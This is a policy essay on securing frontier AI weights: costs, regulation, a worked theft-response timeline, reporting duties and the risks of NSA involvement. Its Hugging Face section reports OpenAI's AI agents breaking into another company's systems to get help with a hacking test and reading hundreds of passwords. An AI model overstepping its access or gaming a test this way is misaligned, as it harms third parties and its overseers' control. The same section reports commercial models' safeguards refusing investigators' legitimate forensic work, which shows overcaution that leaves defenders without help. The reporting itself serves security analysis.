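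Taxpayers also have a reason to contribute, because a theft would harm them too. In the earlier example, the programme saved people outside the firm an expected $4 billion, but the firm needed another $1.2 billion to make the programme worth buying. A subsidy of that size would leave the public an expected $2.8 billion better off. But the government would be subsidising some of the richest companies in the world, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its costs or delay security work until a grant arrived.

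Public money makes more sense for work that would help every lab, because one company has little reason to pay for research its rivals can use. Mitch and colleagues recommend government support for testing confidential computing at the scale of frontier training. They also want prototypes of hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that could protect weights while they are loaded on a chip. Test attacks by the NSA and checks against intelligence files would also cost taxpayers money, but labs can't buy either elsewhere.

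Under SecureAI, taxpayers would pay some of the cost of security even without a subsidy, because labs would include it in the price of their government contracts. This spending would improve security at the government's suppliers, but not at labs that sell only to the public.

### Small firms

Complying with security rules involves many fixed costs, which burden small companies most. A $50 million programme would be 0.5 per cent of the budget of a lab that spends $10 billion a year, but 50 per cent of the budget of a start-up that spends $100 million. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the rules for defence contractors a serious barrier, and that some give up defence work altogether. Free government advice and training have helped, but they don't pay for new equipment.

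SAFE-AI would burden small developers more than it needs to. Its lowest tier has no minimum size, so a university group that trained a small general-purpose model would have to register it and certify that it met the baseline controls. That baseline could be roughly SL3, which Belfield says no AI company was meeting in 2024. Exempting the lowest tier would lose almost no security, because few thieves would bother to steal such a model when they could download a better one for free.

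The FRONTIER Act deals with this objection much better by basing its main duties on spending. Belfield argues more generally that a high computing threshold would confine regulation to perhaps five to ten very large companies, for which compliance would be a small part of the cost of training. One minor flaw is that the bill counts security spending as spending on AI development, so a lab just under the $10 billion threshold could move into the strictest group by spending more on security. Leaving security out of the total would fix this.

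If a small company holds a copy of a frontier model's weights, exempting it from security requirements because of its size would encourage thieves to target it. An evaluation contractor with 20 staff, for example, may be the easiest place to steal the weights. The contractor could avoid most of the cost of securing them by using the model through the lab's interface instead.

### Slower research

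Critics also argue that strict rules would slow American labs while Chinese ones carried on. If American labs are ten months ahead and a theft would give a rival state the whole lead, cutting the chance of theft from 10 per cent to 2 per cent would preserve an average of 0.8 months of that lead. A security programme that delayed research by three weeks would be narrowly worthwhile on these grounds alone, but a three-month delay would not.

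The numbers are illustrative, and they leave out the harm a thief could do with the model, which might matter much more than a lost lead. They still show that the objection is serious for rules that slow down a whole lab. It is much weaker for rules that apply only to the few people and machines with access to the newest weights, or for measures that hardly delay anyone, such as keeping better access records.

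### Regulators who know less than the labs

Mitch and colleagues worry that the government may lack the expertise to write rules for AI and keep them up to date. They also think companies with little say in the rules may do only what they need to pass. The long-outdated guidance for chemical sites is a good reason to take the worry about keeping rules up to date seriously, since AI changes much faster than chemical plants.

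The FRONTIER Act contains a partial answer. The Under Secretary would have to review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year and revoke an assessor's licence if new technology made the assessor's methods obsolete, and could consult panels of experts. Licensed assessors would also have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. This is sensible, but it would shrink an already small pool of qualified assessors, because many people who understand frontier labs have worked for one.

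The shortage would be easier to manage with only a handful of labs to supervise. A regulator overseeing ten companies could assign a few specialists to each, instead of relying on the standard checklist it would need for thousands. It could also borrow testers from NSA or CISA, as SAFE-AI proposes. If the testers take a decoy file the size of the weights out of the building, the regulator can tell that the lab has failed, even if it doesn't know how to secure an accelerator's firmware.

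## Who does what when a theft is under way?

Suppose that at two o'clock on a Saturday morning an intruder starts copying a 2-terabyte model out of a rented data centre at 100 megabits per second. At that rate, about 45 gigabytes leave every hour, and copying the whole file takes roughly 44 hours. Six hours in, an alarm at the cloud provider flags the traffic. The times are invented, but the limits on what each party knows and is allowed to do are real.

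### Who can see it, and who can stop it

Each party sees only part of the theft. The cloud provider knows how much data is leaving, from which machine and to what address. It can't read the data, because the thief has encrypted it, and it may not know that the cluster holds a frontier model. The developer can find out which account opened the weights and whether anyone had approved a transfer. If the receiving server is abroad and the NSA already watches it, the agency may know who uses it.

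Either company can stop the transfer. The provider can block the connection at the edge of its network, and the lab can shut down its virtual machines or cancel the stolen login. But getting permission to do so can be difficult. Cloud companies promise to keep their customers' systems running, and large transfers are often legitimate, such as when a lab sends a new model to another site. The lab's engineer on duty may not have the authority to disconnect an expensive cluster.

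The government generally can't order a company to block the theft, since CISA's binding orders apply only to civilian federal agencies. In July 2026 members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). But halting a model doesn't necessarily stop someone from copying its weights.

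### The same theft, twice

In the first version, the two companies have an ordinary contract. The provider's analyst emails the lab's support address, but nobody reads the message until Saturday night. The lab then has to find the one person who knows about planned transfers. Executives and lawyers spend Sunday deciding whether to disconnect the cluster and how much to tell the provider.

In the second version, the companies have agreed on four things beforehand:

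- The provider knows which clusters hold weights and has a phone number that someone at the lab always answers.
- The lab keeps a list of approved transfers that the provider can check.
- The provider may block any transfer that isn't on the list if the lab doesn't object within an hour, and the lab can't sue it for a false alarm.
- Both companies have named contacts at the FBI and NSA.

| Event | Ordinary contract | Arrangements in advance |
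|---|---|---|
| Alarm at the provider | Hour 6 | Hour 6 |
| Provider reaches someone who can judge the traffic | Hour 20 | Hour 6½ |
| Lab confirms that nobody approved the transfer | Hour 30 | Hour 6¾ |
| Someone with authority orders a block | Hour 42 | Already agreed |
| Provider blocks the connection | Hour 46 | Hour 7 |
| Share of the model copied | All of it | About 16 per cent |
| FBI gets the server's address | Hour 90 | Hour 8 |

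With only the ordinary contract, the companies take 40 hours after the alarm to block the transfer: 14 to find the right person, 10 to check whether the transfer is legitimate, 12 to get permission and 4 to make the change. Better detection software would not have shortened any of these steps.

Even good arrangements would be useless against a much faster theft. At one gigabit per second, the thief would finish copying the file in under four and a half hours, before the alarm went off. The agreement therefore works only if an egress limit slows the copying enough for people to react.

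The main drawback of blocking connections is false alarms. These should cause fairly little disruption on a research cluster, because training can usually continue while one machine's outside connection is down. On a public service, a block could cut off customers, so the provider would need to be more certain of a theft before acting.

Investigators may also want to let an intruder continue, to learn who it is and what other access it has. That can be sensible when the intruder is reading email, but not when it is copying another 2 per cent of a model every hour. Slowing the connection to one megabit per second is a possible compromise. The rest of the file would then take about five months to copy, and for a few hours the thief might think the network was just slow.

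### Identifying the thief and reaching the server

President Obama's 2016 directive on cyber incidents, PPD-41, assigned the FBI to lead the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security (now through CISA) to help the victim repair its systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to coordinate intelligence about the attacker. A lab that calls only CISA may therefore get good advice on repairs but delay the investigation.

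The address the provider sees probably belongs to a rented or hacked machine that the thief uses as a relay. The FBI can get records from an American hosting company by legal order and ask foreign police to do the same abroad. The NSA can compare the address with what it has collected on foreign spy services. Neither agency is likely to identify the thief with confidence over a weekend, which is another reason to block first.

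The lab can't lawfully break into the relay to delete its file, because American computer crime law has no exception for victims. It can ask the hosting company to disconnect the server. Foreign police can seize it, and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, can attack servers abroad if it has the president's authority. These steps are worth trying only while the relay holds the only stolen copy. Under the ordinary contract alone, the FBI gets the relay's address almost two days after the copying finishes, and by then the thief has probably moved the file somewhere safer.

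### What the companies must report

The main federal reporting law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It will require companies in essential industries to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties don't apply until CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed its legal deadline and then aimed for September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). It has since sent the rule to the White House budget office, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November.

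| Duty | Would this theft trigger it? | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Probably, if the final rule covers the lab or provider | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
| California's SB 53 | Only if serious harm follows | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only if serious harm follows | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
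| Coming rules for federal contractors | Only if the intruder also reached sensitive government information | 72 hours | Nearly final in October |
| Super Intelligence Force's reporting system | Probably | None announced | Planned |

CISA's 2024 proposed CIRCIA rule would cover most large companies in the information technology sector, clearly including the big cloud providers and probably the frontier labs. The 72 hours would start when the company reasonably believed an incident had happened. Under the ordinary contract, that might be hour 30, so the report would be due at hour 102. A lab could obey the law and still tell the government more than two days after losing the entire model. The government can use reports on that schedule to warn the next target, but a lab that wants help during a theft has to call voluntarily.

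*California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets the same condition. The New York State Senate's earlier, stricter text made theft of weights reportable if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The governor signed the weaker version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

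A voluntary report to a state might not reach the people who could help. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a secure portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents, so a cloud provider could use it too. State officials "may" pass these reports to the federal government, but they don't have to.

*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) describes a 72-hour deadline for contractors to report breaches of controlled unclassified information. That category would not normally include a commercial model's weights.

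The Super Intelligence Force's system could fill the gap, because it is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks, Stan reports. The task force's leaders have told AI companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". They have not announced a penalty or said how many hours count as a delay, so a lab's lawyers would find it hard to turn this demand into instructions for the engineer on duty.

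### CISA's AI playbook

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after two exercises in which government and industry staff worked through simulated AI incidents. The playbook is a voluntary guide to sharing information about attacks on AI systems, and weaknesses in them, through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with private companies.

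The playbook gives companies checklists of what to send CISA, such as how they noticed the incident, which systems it affected and what technical traces the attacker left. The sender marks how widely CISA may share the information. CISA then checks the information, combines it with what other partners know, and coordinates warnings and help. In the worked case, a lab that had filled in the basic details beforehand could send CISA a useful report within an hour of the block.

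But the playbook doesn't settle who may disconnect a cluster, and no one has to send a report by any deadline. The playbook also depends on CISA having enough people to read the reports. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported in September that the agency was hiring and creating a new structure for coordinating with industry. A lab should check that its 2025 contacts still work at CISA.

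### A real test: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, looking for help with a hacking test they were trying to solve. This was not a theft of frontier weights by a state, but it is still a useful test of coordination because two companies each held part of the evidence and the victim had told the authorities.

- **11 to 13 July:** The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, mostly over a weekend.
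- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement. It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **19 July:** An alarm at OpenAI flagged odd activity in its research systems. Staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, made the connection and told Hugging Face.
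- **21 July:** OpenAI told the public.
- **23 July:** A White House official said that science adviser Michael Kratsios had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

Hugging Face did fairly well at noticing the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that sorts security alerts. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But the company took two days after detecting the attack to end it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. The thief in the worked case needs less than two days to copy a whole model. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

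OpenAI did worse. By its own dates, it took nine days from the start of the break-in to tell Hugging Face; the headline's ten days run to the public announcement. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI noticed the break-in only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It did tell Hugging Face on the same day it had the evidence.

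The most avoidable delay was probably between 17 and 20 July. The companies were already in touch but connected the two incidents only when they compared stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. If it had that name by the 17th, a standing agreement to exchange technical traces might have saved three days.

There is little public sign that the government helped to find the culprit. OpenAI's account of its response mentions lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and outside researchers, but no government agency. Members of Congress were still asking basic questions on 31 July, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), which the subcommittee's Republican chairman also signed. The FBI may have done more in private. Identifying the attacker was unusually easy in this case because OpenAI had the evidence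 and came forward, which a foreign intelligence service would not do.

Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, which looked like misuse. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines. A cloud provider should arrange access to a suitable model before it needs one, particularly if its logs contain a customer's secrets.

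### After the weights are gone

If the thief gets the whole file, the lab first has to work out what was in it. A finished model is ready to use, while an early snapshot needs more training. If the stolen weights were encrypted, the thief needs the key to use them, so the lab has to check whether the key is safe. The lab must also look for other copies the intruder could have reached, which can be slow even with the whole company helping. OpenAI had locked down the weights of the models behind the Hugging Face attack by 23 July, but it found another snapshot from the same family still in light use and shut it down only on the 29th.

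The lab can't switch off the stolen model, but it can make the model less useful to the thief:

- **Change the public model.** A thief can study the stolen weights to find ways round the safeguards of the version that customers use, so the lab may need to retrain or replace it.
- **Help likely victims.** If the model is good at hacking, the lab can use its own copy to find the flaws that the thief will find, and CISA can help get them fixed.
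- **Limit computing power.** Cloud providers can watch for customers running the stolen model, and the government can tighten controls on chips.
- **Recognise the model.** The lab can use questions to which its model gives unusual answers to identify a commercial service that runs on the stolen weights.

These measures work best against a criminal who sells access to the model. A state with its own chips can run it in a closed building, where nobody outside can test it. Indictments and sanctions may discourage another theft, but they won't get the weights back.

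Early detection matters more for weights than for most stolen data, partly because a fraction of a model is worth so little. A thief with 16 per cent of a model's weights might learn something about its design but could not run it, whereas a thief with 16 per cent of a list of card numbers can use every number taken. Stopping the copying near the end helps less, since a thief with 95 per cent of the weights might be able to repair the model with further training.

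Stolen weights keep working after a theft, unlike cards and passwords, which victims can cancel or change. The long time it takes to copy weights partly makes up for this. AI agents may shorten the break-in. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. But agents can't send two terabytes through a slow connection any faster.

Discovering a completed theft within a week is still far better than discovering it a year later, because defenders could use the extra months to fix the weaknesses that the stolen model is best at exploiting. After a year, freely available models would probably have caught up, and the thief would already have had most of the benefit.

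## What are the dangers of involving intelligence agencies?

If a lab lets the NSA test its defences or check its staff, the agency also learns where the lab is weak, what its newest model can do and whom it employs. The NSA could use this knowledge to stop a spy, but other officials could use it to influence what the lab researches, releases or agrees to in a contract. If the details are secret, the lab can't easily object in public.

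### Private requests to slow down

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency also wanted any later work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal this work. On this account, the request for a pause was partly a substitute for better security, since officials would have had less reason to make it if they had trusted the labs to keep their findings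 from China.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of it.

NSA replied on 8 December that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", in a statement that Lotz quotes. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, treats this as an answer to the reports of a pause, but NSA could sincerely say this even if it had asked two companies to pause one kind of research.

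The companies' joint statement of 5 December doesn't mention a pause either. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say that they found the weaknesses separately, reported them promptly and consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". They add that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. It would be odd to say this if nobody had suggested slowing down, so the request was probably real. The claim about rejected models is less certain, because it comes only from one journalist's unnamed sources.

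The evidence is better for a request in June. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Information reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his staff the same explanation for the limited release. Weeks earlier, the president had signed an executive order ruling out compulsory approval of new models. Even without compulsory approval, a company that depends on the government for contracts, export permissions and warnings about spies may find it hard to refuse such a request.

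The government can fairly reply that saying which codes are weak would help people who want to break them, and that labs have stayed free to publish a good deal. In July, Anthropic described two new attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one on a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and one on a shortened version of a widely used cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The findings that the companies later kept secret do affect some current systems, and that is a sensible basis for deciding what to withhold. Some critics also think the government asks too little of labs. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, Senator Elizabeth Warren called the voluntary review of new models a "free pass" for AI companies.

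But the government can keep a weakness secret without keeping its requests secret. Officials could publish how many models they have asked labs to delay, and under what authority, without naming any cipher. Silence also does harm. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how, lacking information, people spread rumours that banks and much of the internet would soon be vulnerable.

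A lab may not learn why officials are worried about its model. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) points out that NSA's director decides when to share the government's assessments with developers and researchers. A lab that disagreed with a request to delay might have to argue against a test result it hadn't seen.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

NSA is part of the Pentagon, which in March 2026 formally declared Anthropic, one of the leading AI labs, a risk to national security. The Pentagon's security agency had earlier given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute was about the terms of use for Claude, not weak security or stolen weights.

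The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened next:

- **24 February:** Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise he would name it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
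- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **27 February:** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed the formal designation.
- **4 March:** Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, wrote to Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

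Hegseth's two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that it was too important to do without. The Pentagon made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged its use of each in a different court.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law, section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
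| Who counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The designation was unlawful | The designation stands |

The California judge found that the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic had a hidden way into Claude. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the military, it can't see how the model is used, change it or switch it off. The judge added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

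The appeals court, voting two to one, accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

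*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the best case for the Pentagon, arguing that an army can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's February statement did.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed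 three major rulings that favoured the government.

### What the dispute does to trust

Michael based his memorandum recommending the designation partly on the fact that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. If a single question could be treated as evidence of a security risk, a lab's lawyers will worry about how a full report on its weaknesses could be used. Michael is now also responsible for building the system through which labs will report security incidents.

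Suppose a theft would cost a lab $10 billion, and NSA's help would cut the chance of theft from 10 per cent to 6 per cent, making the help worth $400 million to the lab. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. If a similar designation would cost the lab $8 billion, NSA's help is no longer worthwhile once opening the network raises the chance of designation by 5 percentage points. The numbers in this example are invented, but it suggests that even a modest loss of trust could outweigh a real gain in security.

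So far, the dispute has not ended cooperation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model while the military argued in court that the company's tools were a danger. Anthropic also briefed officials on Mythos before giving outsiders access, and it reported its cryptography findings after the designation. This is good evidence that a lab and an agency can cooperate during a lawsuit. But a lab can choose what to tell officials in a briefing, and it loses that control when it admits testers to its network.

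NSPM-11 forbids vendors from disabling military AI systems without government approval, which complicates securing the weights. A lab can protect weights on someone else's machines by holding the decryption key itself, but on a military network this would also let the lab disable the model by withholding the key. A lab that discovered a theft might also want to replace every copy of the stolen model at once, but it would have to ask the government before replacing the military's copy. A reasonable solution would be for the military to hold the key to its own copy, under a contract that specifies in advance who can order a replacement after a theft.

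### An agency that attacks as well as defends

The NSA breaks into foreign computers and helps protect American ones. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at a conference in 2026, "We want access to all the models." DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy on government machines or testing a model's security. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

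An agency that depends on a lab's models has a stronger interest in keeping them from rivals, so its work in spying and in protecting labs can support each other. The two conflict when the NSA finds a flaw in equipment that both sides use. Suppose the flaw gives access to the small computers that manage servers, and American labs and Chinese data centres use the same type. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, the labs become safer, but the agency loses a way into China's data centres. If it says nothing, a Chinese spy who finds the same flaw can use it to steal weights from an American lab.

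NSA has a mixed record on deciding when to tell companies about flaws in their software. The worst known case is EternalBlue, a method of attacking Microsoft Windows that the agency used for more than five years, according to former officials who spoke to The Washington Post in 2017. NSA warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the method. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and a group called the Shadow Brokers published the method the next month. In May, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals that had not installed the fix.

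In January 2020, by contrast, NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw it had found in the way Windows checks digital certificates, and let the company credit the agency publicly. Microsoft had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaw before the fix came out.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process, a written procedure whose current rules date from 2017, now governs these choices. Officials from ten departments and agencies weigh the intelligence value of a flaw against the harm it could do if someone else found it. The Commerce and Energy departments take part alongside the spy agencies, though NSA provides the secretariat. NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its own earlier review. But that figure doesn't show how long the agency used the flaws before disclosing them, or how dangerous the ones it withheld were.

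The cryptography episode raises the same question, because a code-breaking agency could have its own reasons for wanting a mathematical weakness kept secret. The evidence so far mostly favours NSA. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that on 2 December NSA told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, and urged everyone to move to newer standards. Following that advice also makes people harder for NSA to spy on.

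Cryptographers remain suspicious of NSA because of an older case. In 2006, the US standards agency NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual EC that NSA had promoted. The next year, researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it might be able to predict its output, and so read messages that relied on it. In 2013, NIST advised people to stop using it after documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that NSA had deliberately weakened it. A lab that accepts encryption equipment on NSA's recommendation should therefore have independent experts examine the design.

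### Agencies lose secrets too

Intelligence agencies have suffered the kind of theft that AI labs fear. In 2016 a CIA employee copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. The CIA's internal review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure is 17 times the size of a 2-terabyte model. The agency did not properly monitor the system's users, and it learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The reviewers admitted that if a foreign state had taken the tools without publishing them, the CIA might still not have known.

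Labs also want help with vetting their staff, but the files this produces can be stolen. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had taken background investigation records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Such files list debts, past drug use and relatives abroad. Putting a lab's researchers through the same kind of investigation may catch a spy, but it also creates records that could help a foreign service identify which of them it could bribe or threaten.

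The danger remains. In November 2026, a system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was breached. But some alarming stories are false. *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, from Straight Arrow News, corrects a widely shared claim that AI hacked the NSA.

Labs aren't necessarily better at keeping secrets. Contractors got into Mythos with a borrowed login, and OpenAI's own agents read hundreds of its passwords and keys. But an agency can't lose weights or security plans it doesn't hold, and NSA can usually test and advise a lab without keeping its own copy of either.

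### Employees, customers and concentrated power

Vetting mistakes could be especially unfair to foreign staff, who also have less protection in the government's AI policy. The privacy group EPIC notes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the constitution also protects non-citizens in the United States. EPIC also says the Biden memorandum came with a framework that banned some government uses of AI and required extra checks on others, and that NSPM-11 has no equivalent.

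Klare reports that the new memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance of US citizens, and Kosiba says that people will always check whether NSA's use of AI complies with the law. Anthropic argued that obeying the law isn't enough, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency could combine scattered records that it may lawfully hold into a detailed picture of someone's life.

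A lab's servers also hold millions of customers' private conversations with its models. NSA staff searching for an intruder might come across them, and some customers would leave if they thought a spy agency was reading what they wrote. Finding someone who is stealing weights mostly requires records of logins, file access and network traffic, so a lab can keep customers' conversations on separate systems and deny the NSA staff access to them.

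Employees may also become more careful about what they say. In the California case, 38 people who work at major AI companies told the court that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" about how AI could go wrong. This could harm security, because the staff who criticise their company's safeguards are often the first to notice a weakness.

A larger worry is that securing weights could leave the strongest models under the control of a few companies and one government. The highest level of protection for weights rules out public access from the protected network. If officials also choose which partners may try a new model, and intelligence agencies get it early, the government could use it for months before universities, journalists or opposition politicians could. In that time, it could use the model for surveillance or propaganda as well as defence.

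The Mythos export controls are a small example of how quickly official decisions can narrow access to a model. According to Straight Arrow News, they were the first that the United States had applied directly to an AI model. They cut off allied countries, and with them Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests such models for danger. Even the NSA's red teams lost access in June, because their permission came through an Anthropic programme for selected organisations, according to an official cited by Defense One (2026). The administration has since lifted the restrictions, DiMolfetta reports.

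Weak security also affects who holds power, because a foreign government that steals the weights can use the model for surveillance and propaganda too, without American courts or newspapers to restrain it. People who worry about the US government can therefore still support protecting weights, but an agreement for an agency to protect a model should not also give that agency a right to use it. The NSA can buy access under a separate contract, as other customers do.

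### Limits on the agencies

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1980s, after President Reagan gave NSA a large role in protecting computers outside the military. The Computer Security Act of 1987 put a civilian body, now NIST, in charge of security standards for the government's unclassified systems and left NSA to give technical advice. A civilian agency could likewise be the labs' main contact, with NSA advising it. But formal authority is not a sufficient safeguard, since NIST had it when it approved the Dual EC generator. The civilian agency also needs enough experts of its own to recognize and reject bad advice from NSA.

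Written limits on the use of information would answer labs' fears more directly. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act already restricts what the government can do with the threat information that companies give it, including its use to regulate their lawful activities. It was not written to keep a lab's admissions out of a dispute like Anthropic's. An agreement between a lab and NSA could close that gap with four rules:

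- The testers use what they find only to fix weaknesses and warn other likely victims.
- They don't pass it to officials who buy AI, control exports or enforce other laws against the lab.
- They take away no weights, training methods or customers' data.
- They can break the second rule to report a crime or an immediate danger, but must tell an outside reviewer when they do.

American aviation has a working example of such separation. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, agrees not to use these reports to punish pilots, except in cases such as crimes and accidents. NASA has no power over pilots, so it has little reason to misuse what they tell it. A body that received labs' reports would need to be just as independent of the Pentagon's contract negotiators.

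Inspectors general could check whether the NSA keeps its promises. They work inside agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head, and they can read classified files that a lab's lawyers can't. Their independence is limited because the president can dismiss them. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17, including the Pentagon's. A lab would be safer if its agreement also let it go to court over a breach of the rules, in a closed hearing if necessary.

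Reports to Congress are useful only if the law specifies what they must contain. Section 3252 required Hegseth to explain the designation of Anthropic to congressional committees. He sent letters, but the California court found that they did not describe any less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered. The government's reports on software flaws are slightly better. According to the first public one, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including 10 they had earlier decided to keep secret, but it left out how many they were still keeping secret. For AI labs, a useful report would include the number of requests to pause research or delay a model, the legal basis for each, and how often a lab refused.
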